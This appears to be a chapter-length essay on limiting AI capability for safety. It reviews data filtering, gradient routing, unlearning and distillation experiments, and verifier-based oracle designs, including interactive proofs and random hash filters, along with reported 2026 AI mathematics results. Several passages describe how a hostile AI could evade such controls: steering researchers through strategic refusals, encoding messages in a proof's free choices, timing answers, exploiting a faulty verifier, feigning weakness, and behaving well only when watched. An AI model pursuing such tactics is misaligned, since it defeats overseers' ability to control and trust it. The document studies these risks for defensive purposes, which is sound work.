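Proponents of the ceiling most want help with alignment research, but it is the work least suited to a system limited to one domain. Hubinger judged that a science-only system could not do it at all, because the subject is how to make AI systems serve people, and the system's safety depends on its not thinking about people. He mentioned that the system might instead work on technologies that could help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain in a computer, but he was unsure whether this would work. Narrow systems could still do parts of the job, such as proving that a small program meets its specification, but human researchers would have to choose the specification and decide whether a collection of such proofs made an AI safe.

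## Experiments that withhold or remove knowledge

Other researchers have tried to make a model ignorant of a chosen subject, rather than adding skill in one subject to a general model. They leave the subject out of the training text, confine what the model learns about it to a part of the network that they later delete, or train a finished model to stop using that knowledge. Most of them want to prevent misuse, such as someone getting a model's help with a biological weapon. Their experiments also matter for the ceiling argument because they show how precisely developers can remove one ability and whether it stays removed.

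### Leaving a subject out of the training text

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. *Data filtering* removes unwanted material from this text before pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a two-step filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. First, a program searched every training document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. Second, a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, scored the remaining documents and rejected those above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training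 the model.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the main collection. They measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this four-option test, so they also made versions that were harder to game. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

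The ignorance also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models resisted learning it more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large amount of training in absolute terms, since anybody able to do a little of it could probably do more. Collecting the text may be harder, since the research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

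A boxed research system may never face an attacker of this kind, but its developers will probably keep training it for its job, and harmless training can accidentally undo a safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* also tests this case, which matters more for the ceiling. The filtered models gained no knowledge of the missing subject from further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject, quickly stopped working under the same training.

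Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained a model from scratch. Its accuracy on questions about these subjects was 30.8%, against 33.7% for an unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The unfiltered model was therefore not much better than guessing, and filtering reduced its margin from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code, and left for later work the question of whether the effect withstands further training.

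Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can fail. One classifier did best at identifying harmful documents in a set that language models had written for the purpose. But when they added it as a second step in the real filter, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained without a filter. They suspect that the real training text differed too much from the artificial documents.

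Both projects removed whole documents, although a mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens to try to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. They labelled tokens using an existing model whose internal activity other researchers had broken down into thousands of features, such as "references to health and medical information". They marked tokens that strongly activated the medical features, and neighbouring tokens that activated them more weakly, then trained a small classifier on these labels to find medical tokens in the full collection. During pretraining, they ignored the model's errors in predicting medical tokens, and in a second version they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

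The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest model trained with blank markers was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model, answering a health question, described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

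Rathi and Radford found that removing a model's medical knowledge made it easier to train to decline medical questions, although such a model might have been harder to control because it could not recognise what it should refuse. The model with blank markers refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals on other subjects. They think this task was easy because the model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The filtered models did struggle to tell one branch of medicine from another, so developers could not easily give them different rules for each.

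### Confining knowledge so that developers can delete it

A filter gives no protection against the documents it misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that tolerates some mislabelling. In ordinary training, every example produces a *gradient*, which indicates how to adjust each parameter to improve the model's prediction. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by chosen weights as it passes back through the network. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged and a weight of 0 blocks it, so developers can make text on one subject train mainly one region of the network. After training, they delete that region.

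The method can remove more than its users have labelled. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal signals. That position also came to represent related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this effect *absorption*. Once one part of the network helps to predict text on a subject, it also reduces the errors on similar text, so the rest of the network has less to learn about that subject.

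They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing just 20 terms. Deleting the region damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training and then showed it two examples of virology text. Its *loss* (a measure of prediction error) was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The gap barely changed when they excluded the 20 terms from the calculation, so the model had lost more than those terms. Two examples are a much weaker test of lasting ignorance than the hundreds of millions of tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

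A later version of the method is stricter about what reaches the rest of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, divide the parameters into a small set for the unwanted subject, *θ*ᵤ, and a large set for everything else, *θ*ₑ. Training then works as follows:

1. On text labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but only *θ*ᵤ changes.
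2. On text that is confidently labelled as harmless, *θ*ᵤ is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
3. On all other text, both sets change as usual.
4. After training, developers set *θ*ᵤ to zero for good.

Shilov and colleagues first removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model that had learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it in. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

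Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles from the training data, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the new method left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It slowed training on general knowledge by 5–6%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text, so the results do not show what a larger model could still do with the subject.

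### Unlearning, and distilling the result into a fresh model

*Unlearning* starts from a finished model, so developers don't have to label all the training data or repeat pretraining. They need only a small sample of the material the model should lose and another of the material it should keep. One method trains the model to make worse predictions on the first sample while preserving its predictions on the second. Another trains it to give every possible next token equal probability on the unwanted subject. A third, called RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on that subject in a random direction.

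Unlearning methods such as RMU often hide an ability without removing it. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model that had unlearned biology through RMU recovered it after 13 million tokens of further biology training. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens, and the strictly filtered model and the model with the deleted region each needed 92 million. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap for medicine in their largest models, where undoing RMU took about a thirteenth as much training as undoing their best filter.

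Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that even when unlearning looks perfect, the lost knowledge can be easy to recover. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and a second on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost matched on both Korean and English text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A new network trained to imitate the same English-only model had no such advantage.

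Two models can give almost identical answers even though one of them retains an ability that a little training would restore. This makes it hard to certify that a system is below a capability ceiling by asking it questions. Trying to teach the model the missing subject is a better test, although a model that learns slowly in that test could still learn quickly under a kind of training its developers had not tried.

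The same experiment suggested a remedy, *distillation*, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Developers already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues unlearned a subject in one model and distilled that model into a fresh network. The fresh network learned the wanted behaviour without the hidden ability, and in some cases it relearned the subject nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered text.

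Starting from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. Its parameters after the damage are

*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*) × *θ*(unlearned) + *α* × *β* × *N*,

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength and *α* sets how much of the old model to replace. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, and at *α* = 1 none of the old model is left. More damage makes the removal last longer but costs more to repair. At its strongest setting, the method lasted as well as perfect filtering for 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

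Lee and colleagues also used the method on arithmetic, removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Because these are skills rather than facts, the result is closer to what a domain limit requires. In the best model before distillation, accuracy after unlearning was 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division.

Their most realistic test was less successful. They removed knowledge related to biological and computer attacks from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The method slowed relearning, but it lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88%, and rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining collection. That is plausible, since the arithmetic and language models had far more repair, but testing it would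 require a longer repair.

### Facts that a model infers or reads later

A filter that removes every statement of a fact may leave clues to it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models could combine such clues when each appeared in a different training example. One model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. Others learned that a coin was biased from single coin flips, or identified a function *f* from pairs of numbers *x* and *f*(*x*). The models did this without writing out any reasoning and without examples in the prompt.

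These puzzles were probably easier than recovering a censored fact, because many training examples concerned the same hidden quantity. In a collection of hundreds of billions of tokens, the clues to a fact might be rare and would not share a label. But much of what scientists do is infer things from scattered evidence. If a system is good enough at this to be a useful researcher, developers should expect it to recover some of what they withheld.

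It is unclear how this problem changes with scale. Filtering worked better in larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. They want researchers to extend the measurements beyond 7 billion parameters. Labelling may also become harder. To identify medical content, Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they were training, and the developer of the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to use.

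A system can also use information it never learned if someone supplies it in text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the removed subject with a language model's help, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering made it harder for the models to use the supplied text, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and he expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models become more capable.

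He is writing about models that anyone can download and modify. A developer who confines the model has more control over what it reads, so confinement and filtering can support each other. The developer could withhold internet access and supply only papers relevant to the current problem. This works quite well for proving a stated theorem, but less well for research in which nobody knows beforehand which papers will matter. Even then, Rathi and Radford point to one remaining advantage, which is that a monitor has much more to notice when a model must work out a missing subject step by step in writing than when it can answer from memory.

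### What developers could withhold to prevent takeover

Facts about pathogens are a good target for filtering because they are precise, appear in a small share of documents, and are not needed by a system for mathematics. Withholding them could close off one route to takeover. If that was the easiest route, the danger threshold, D, rises while the usefulness threshold, U, barely changes. If the system could take over more easily by deceiving its operators or breaking into computers, D does not change.

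Strategic skill is much harder to isolate. A model can learn about planning from a novel, a military history or somebody's account of renovating a kitchen. Many kinds of research require programming, and most work with people requires understanding them. Cloud and colleagues call such abilities *entangled* because wanted and unwanted tasks depend on some of the same computation. They also note that many training goals may reinforce the same ability, which is the learning counterpart of instrumental convergence. They hope that gradient routing could remove less than a filter would, but they accept that it may be impossible to remove an entangled ability without damaging others.

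The medicine experiment did little damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which is encouraging for neighbouring subjects. But sentences about patients are fairly easy to recognise, and it is much less clear which sentences teach a model to anticipate an opponent. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier selects text by its subject, when the aim is to find whatever text improves the unwanted ability. For strategy, those two sets of text are likely to differ greatly.

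O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They offer this as an explanation for the mixed results of filters for toxic text, which have sometimes left models easier to manipulate. Strategic skill is not a tendency in this sense, but a model can also pick it up almost anywhere in its training text, which makes it similarly hard to filter out.

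Cloud and colleagues did separate two *behaviours*, in a very simple setting. An agent on a five-by-five grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and its trainers wanted it to reach only diamonds. They could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when watched and went to nearby ones when not. With gradient routing, they trained a separate module for each destination and then relied on the diamond module. This worked about as well with 5% of squares under observation as the other methods did with 30%. The method is promising for systems that behave well only under observation, but people must be able to recognise at least some examples of the bad behaviour, and what remains after the unwanted module is removed has to work on its own.

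Developers might do better to withhold information about how people test and monitor AI systems, which is a narrower subject than strategy. A system without this information would find it harder to recognise a test or plan around its overseers. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage work. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about traps for AI systems and about monitoring the systems' written reasoning, and they hypothesise that their results would carry over. Neither team tested the idea. O'Brien has described early work on measuring how much discussion of AI control and evaluation popular training datasets contain, in the hope of training models without it.

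A study that O'Brien lists on his LessWrong page tested how training text about AI affects models, and it concerns their motives more than their abilities. Models pretrained on text about misaligned AIs became less aligned, while synthetic text about well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect, and the differences persisted through later training. Filtering out stories and papers about misaligned AIs might therefore make a system both less inclined to deceive its developers and worse at doing so.

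A theorem prover does not need papers on AI oversight, but developers who wanted help with alignment research would have to supply many of the withheld papers in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models had little trouble using information supplied this way.

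## Answers that a machine can check

Removing knowledge from a system does little good if the system has to read papers containing that knowledge to do its work. Developers can instead use a checker that discards every answer it cannot verify, like the one in the earlier example of a mathematical oracle. Such a checker is the best support for premise 5, that a system which is not fully aligned will still do the work. This leaves open what a hostile system could do with answers that pass the check, and how much valuable work has answers that a machine can check.

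### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky worked out the extreme case in the outline of a dialogue. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob looks for ways it could go wrong and requires that a restricted design gain enough safety to make up for the usefulness it loses.

Alice first puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to Earth for its answers. Bob doubts that people can foresee everything a far more intelligent system might do with the link. She then runs the AI inside layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about people. Bob replies that it could deduce a lot from its own code. Next, she limits the answers to a few bits and fixes when they leave the chamber. When Bob asks what use a few bits could be, Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. But nobody could tell if a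 hostile system had named the policy that suited it, as it would.

Her last design requires no trust. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual axioms of mathematics. The AI writes a proof and passes it to a verifier, which checks every step and outputs a 1 if the proof is valid and a 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the apparatus, so nobody reads the proof.

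Bob agrees that this might work. The AI cannot make a sound verifier emit a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. If the theorem has a proof, the AI can choose only whether to supply one, since every valid proof produces the same 1. The AI also has no gatekeeper to persuade, unlike in Yudkowsky's role-plays.

Bob now complains that the system is useless. He grants that it could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead. But he speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked on the theory of alignment. Its researchers almost never knew exactly which theorem they wanted without also knowing whether it could be proved, and when they did, that lasted about a week. Most of their work was coming up with the theorems, so Bob estimates that having the box from the start would have put their field a week or a month ahead.

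Alice asks whether the AI could also suggest the theorems. Bob objects that this would let it convey much more information and give it wide influence over the design of future AI systems. The AI might present an attractive framework, with valid proofs, that contained a trap nobody had thought to rule out.

Bob's estimate describes one institute with an unusually conceptual style of research, and he gives it from memory. But his general point, that a proof checker helps only people who already have a precise question, does not depend on the figure.

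### Certificates for other problems

In 2022 Simon Fischer argued on LessWrong that the same arrangement could answer many questions besides whether a theorem is provable. He started from the fact that some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this 600-digit number have a factor of fewer than 200 digits?" is an NP problem, and the factor itself is the certificate. "Is there a circuit of at most 500 gates that gives the right output for each of these 10,000 inputs?" is another, with the circuit diagram as its certificate.

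In what Fischer calls an NP-oracle, the AI sends a certificate to the verifier, which discards the certificate and releases one bit. A reader pointed out that an engineer would then learn that a design exists, but not what it is. Fischer proposes obtaining the design through a long series of yes-or-no questions, which requires a verifier that can confirm a "no" as well as a "yes".

### Proving that nothing exists

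One valid circuit proves that a circuit exists, but proving that none of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates works is much harder. Fischer turns to *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier. The verifier's advantage is that it can make random choices that the prover cannot see.

In a familiar example, a colour-blind man tests his friend's claim that two balls have different colours. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and the probability of twenty correct answers in a row is about one in a million. If she does answer correctly twenty times in a row, he can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

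A standard protocol does something similar for the claim that no certificate exists. The verifier first rewrites the rules for a valid certificate as a polynomial *p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), which equals 1 when the bits *x*₁ to *x*ₙ form a valid certificate and 0 when they do not. The sum of *p* over all 2ⁿ combinations is the number of valid certificates, so the AI has to prove that the sum is 0:

1. The AI sends a polynomial *g*₁ in a single variable. It claims that *g*₁ is what the sum becomes when *x*₁ is left open.
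2. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = 0.
3. The verifier picks a random number *r*₁, puts it in place of *x*₁, and asks the AI to justify the value *g*₁(*r*₁) in the same way, with *x*₂ left open. They repeat this for every variable.
4. The verifier calculates *p*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) itself and compares it with the last value the AI claimed.

They do the arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ, so a sum above 0 cannot become 0. If the sum is not 0, the AI must send a false polynomial to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so they almost always differ at a randomly chosen point. The AI's chance of passing every round with a false claim is at most *nd*/2ⁿ, which is less than one in 10²⁶ for 100 variables and degree 20.

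Adi Shamir extended the idea in 1990 to show that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that a verifier can settle in polynomial time by questioning a prover it doesn't trust. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes perfect play in many board games generalised to boards of any size. In principle, a modest program could question an untrusted AI about problems far beyond NP and almost never accept a false answer.

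Fischer did not know how much extra work the protocol would require of the AI, but it could be enormous, since *g*₁ alone is a sum over 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. An AI might have a clever argument that no certificate exists and still be unable to calculate that sum. If it can write the argument out as a formal proof, an ordinary proof checker can verify it with far less computation, so interactive proofs are worth using only where no proof of manageable length exists.

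### How much the AI can still choose

A correct certificate may still contain a message. An AI that can bring about any of *N* acceptable outcomes has log₂ *N* bits of choice. A proof can be written in many acceptable ways, because its author can rename variables, reorder lemmas and choose between methods. If the AI could freely vary half the bits of a 10,000-bit proof without making it invalid, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ acceptable proofs, and the AI would have 5,000 bits of choice, which would also reach anyone who read the proof.

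Fischer removes this freedom by accepting only one answer, the shortest certificate that comes first in lexicographic (dictionary) order. If the shortest certificates are 0110, 0111 and 1010, the AI must give 0110. The verifier finds this certificate by asking yes-or-no questions, and the AI has to prove each answer. To find the length, the verifier asks whether there is a certificate shorter than a given number of bits, and each answer halves the range of possible lengths. It then asks whether any certificate of that length begins with 0. In this example the answer is yes, so it asks about 00. The answer is no, so the certificate begins with 01. The verifier continues in this way until it has every bit.

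For a unique answer known to be 1,000 bits long, this takes 1,000 questions. The AI cannot give a false answer, but it can refuse to answer. If people stop at the first refusal, the AI can refuse at any one of the 1,000 questions or answer them all, so it chooses among 1,001 outcomes, which is about 10 bits. If the length were unknown but at most 1,024 bits, finding it would take ten more questions and would hardly change this figure.

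| What people receive | Possible outcomes | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict on one theorem that the AI can prove | 2 | 1 |
| A 10,000-bit proof, half of it freely variable | 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 5,000 |
| A unique 1,000-bit answer, stopping at the first refusal | 1,001 | About 10 |
| The same answer, with each bit asked for separately and refusals ignored | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| The same answer, released only when complete | 2 | 1 |

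The last row requires only a small change to the design. A program asks the questions inside the box and releases either the whole answer or a notice of failure. The fourth row shows how easily impatient people could undo the protection. If they asked for each bit of the answer separately and carried on after every refusal, the pattern of refusals would be as long as the answer.

These figures count an AI's choices, not the harm it could do with them, and they apply to one problem at a time. A commenter on Fischer's later work thought an AI could perhaps conquer the world with a kilobyte delivered through answers and refusals, which would take about 8,000 questions.

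### Refusals, timing and faulty checkers

Fischer considers strategic refusal a potentially fatal obstacle. Suppose researchers are comparing two ways to build their next AI. A hostile oracle can steer their choice using only valid proofs, by proving every theorem they submit about the first and none about the second. They conclude that the first is easier to understand, so they build it.

Researchers can't tell from a single refusal whether an oracle is unwilling or unable to answer. Fischer suggests giving problems of various estimated difficulty to different AIs, and modifying or abandoning any AI that fails where it should succeed. This works only if researchers can estimate difficulty, and several AIs might independently adopt the same refusal strategy. Researchers could also fix the whole sequence of questions in advance, including how each question depends on earlier answers. Refusals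 could then steer them only along branches they had already considered, but few research projects can be planned so completely.

A capability ceiling would make it harder for a system to steer people by refusing to answer questions. To do this, the system must predict how people will respond over many questions, perhaps without ever seeing the results. That would be very hard for a system that is only slightly better than people at mathematics and is poor at strategy.

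Timing is easier to deal with. If an answer could leave the box at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, the AI would gain 10 more bits of choice. The box can remove them by releasing every result at the same fixed time and treating a late answer as a refusal.

A faulty verifier is more serious because all the counts above assume that the verifier rejects false claims. If a bug let the AI get any claim accepted, it could send any 1,000-bit message in place of the unique answer, which would give it 1,000 bits of choice instead of 10. The verifier must also process long inputs written by a system that may be hostile, so developers have good reason to keep it small and simple.

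Even without a bug or a hostile AI, people can ask for the wrong thing. If they specify a sorting program only by requiring its output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Fischer makes the same point about using an oracle to find new AI designs that minimise a mathematical measure of error. The oracle would have no choice about which design to return, but the design might still be unsafe for the same reasons as other AI designs.

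### Choosing at random among acceptable answers

Engineers rarely need the first answer in dictionary order and would accept any design that works. Fischer's 2024 post *How to safely use an optimizer* gives a method for such cases. Let *S* be the set of outputs that pass an automatic test, and *D* the outputs in *S* that are dangerous because they also serve the AI's own aims. Fischer assumes that *D* is far smaller than *S*, since few designs that meet the stated goal will also meet a demanding hidden one.

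Before asking for an answer, people pick a *hash function* at random. This is a rule that assigns each possible output a number from 0 to *m* − 1, and they accept only outputs numbered 0. About one output in *m* survives. If |*S*| and |*D*| are the sizes of the two sets, then:

- the chance that any dangerous output survives is at most |*D*|/*m*;
- the chance that no acceptable output survives is less than *m*/|*S*|.

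*m* should therefore be far above |*D*| and far below |*S*|. Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ acceptable outputs and 2²⁰ dangerous ones, and *m* is 2⁴⁰. Each chance is then at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Roughly 2²⁰ acceptable outputs survive, which reduces the AI's choice from 60 bits to 20. As *m* grows, fewer survive, and the result gets closer to a random draw from everything that passes the test.

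Choosing *m* is difficult because nobody can count the dangerous outputs. Fischer thinks it should be feasible, since plans for taking over the world are so hard to devise that the two sets must differ in size by many orders of magnitude. But small format details can change both sizes. If every design may include a 40-bit comment that has no effect, there are 2⁶⁰ dangerous outputs instead of 2²⁰, and an *m* of 2⁴⁰ will let about a million of them through. People would have to remove such padding or raise *m* to match. They might also be tempted to lower *m* whenever the AI failed to answer, which would reward it for refusing until *m* was low enough for a dangerous output to survive.

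The writer Gwern replied that Fischer was defending against the wrong threat. A plan can be dangerous because it leaves something out, such as a routine security precaution, and plans with such gaps are common enough to survive a random filter easily. Fischer answered that these are ordinary security problems, which people can address by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet, and that removing a superintelligent adversary is still extremely useful. Both seem right about the threat they have in mind. The filter removes answers selected for a hidden purpose but doesn't protect against plans that are merely careless.

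Gwern also argued that a single bit could be enough if it decided between a secure component and a commonly misconfigured one. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with two surviving outputs cannot choose which detail differs between them. It must pick one of two designs that the hash function has left more or less at random, and they will probably not differ in the detail relevant to the AI's goal.

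A third objection came from a reader who doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare among plans that change the world, because most such plans deploy technology that could also be used to take over. Fischer accepts that the method suits only modest goals and calls it a last resort.

The most important reply for the ceiling argument was that developers would want to use the weakest system that could do the job, but each added constraint, such as a random filter, might require a stronger system and so raise the usefulness threshold. Fischer liked the idea of using the weakest adequate system but doubted that anyone could reliably measure how weak a system was, particularly if it pretended to be weaker than it was.

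### AI mathematics in 2026

Some evidence now supports Bob's concession that an oracle could advance mathematics by decades. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose arguments came from one of its models. Each problem the paper addresses had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten proofs came with files in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and that none of the files contained Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

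In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to The Next Web, the company said that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to show that they do not. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours.

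On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had expanded these tests because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

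Only about 42% of the main results have machine-checked proofs, according to figures from OpenAI's repository reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised another fourteen. A proof checker would have caught that error, but the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, as *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes.

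Expert review is much slower. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts and found seven notable. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A reader could reasonably treat the formalised results as probably correct and the others as promising claims.

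Later results vary as much in how far outsiders can check them. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a thin needle. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and released the model's output for both. A third announcement concerned the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, but the 1,147-page proof remained private while five physicists decided what to do with it, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports.

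None of this is nearly as secure as the provability oracle. OpenAI published the proofs because mathematicians want to read them. If each of the 722 manuscripts contained only 10,000 freely chosen bits, the collection would contain more than seven million. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. He asks for this in the interest of open science, but the list would also help people check for strategic refusal, because they need to know which problems the model failed to solve before they can look for a pattern.

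### What a Lean proof establishes

When Lean accepts a proof, its *kernel*, a small program that does the final checking, has confirmed that a formal statement follows from the axioms used. Someone still has to check that those axioms are standard, because an author can add one that assumes the conclusion. This is easy because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

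A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the Lean proof doesn't establish whether the paper's argument is correct. Anyone who built on a lemma from the paper would be relying on unchecked work.

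People carefully review each new problem before it enters the public benchmark on Lean's website, and a program then checks every submitted solution. This division of labour is sensible because people only need to read the short problem statements, not the much longer proofs.

A checker also does not test whether a result is new, important or properly credited. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A checker does not make a proof readable either. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts "AI slop". If a Lean proof accompanies a text that nobody can follow, readers learn little more than they would from the provability oracle's one bit.

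### Finding the theorems

The 2026 results show that checkable work can matter, but Bob had already granted that an oracle could transform mathematics. His objection was that alignment researchers need help finding theorems, and there is less evidence that AI can do this. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because the questions were oddly specific or went against what experts expected. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. thezvi thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures.

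The suspicion, if correct, weakens Bob's claim that the machine would be useless and makes his fear of a machine that suggests theorems more relevant. The checker guarantees that each theorem is true, whoever thought of it. But the AI would choose which theorems people saw, and a selection of true theorems could still lead them towards a bad design.

Getting proofs quickly may help even when people choose all the theorems. A researcher with a vague idea about how to make an AI accept correction could write fifty precise versions and submit them all. If forty were provable and ten were false, the researcher might learn from the pattern which assumption mattered. Bob treats finding a theorem and proving it as separate stages when he estimates a week or a month, but fast answers could speed up the search for the theorem too. The benefit is modest, and someone still has to express the idea mathematically.

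### Software with proofs

Verified software is the nearest practical use, because a program is a mathematical object and its author can prove that it meets a specification. People have done this for the C compiler CompCert and the operating system kernel seL4, but the proofs took specialists years. An AI that could write such proofs in hours would let people verify much more software.

People have to run the program after verifying it, so they cannot destroy it as they can a proof. Many programs will meet the same specification, which leaves the AI a lot of choice. Fischer thinks his random filter would suit this case well, because programs with elaborate hidden flaws should be rare among the correct ones. A good specification reduces the danger further by ruling out particular flaws. For example, it can require that a program never writes outside its own memory, whatever input it receives.

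A boxed system could use these methods to improve the software of its own box and verifier, which would raise the danger threshold for its successor. People could specify much of what they wanted from that software, such as that no data leave except through one channel. But nobody has yet formally stated what it means for an AI to have the aims its developers intend, so a proof checker would have no theorem about alignment to check.

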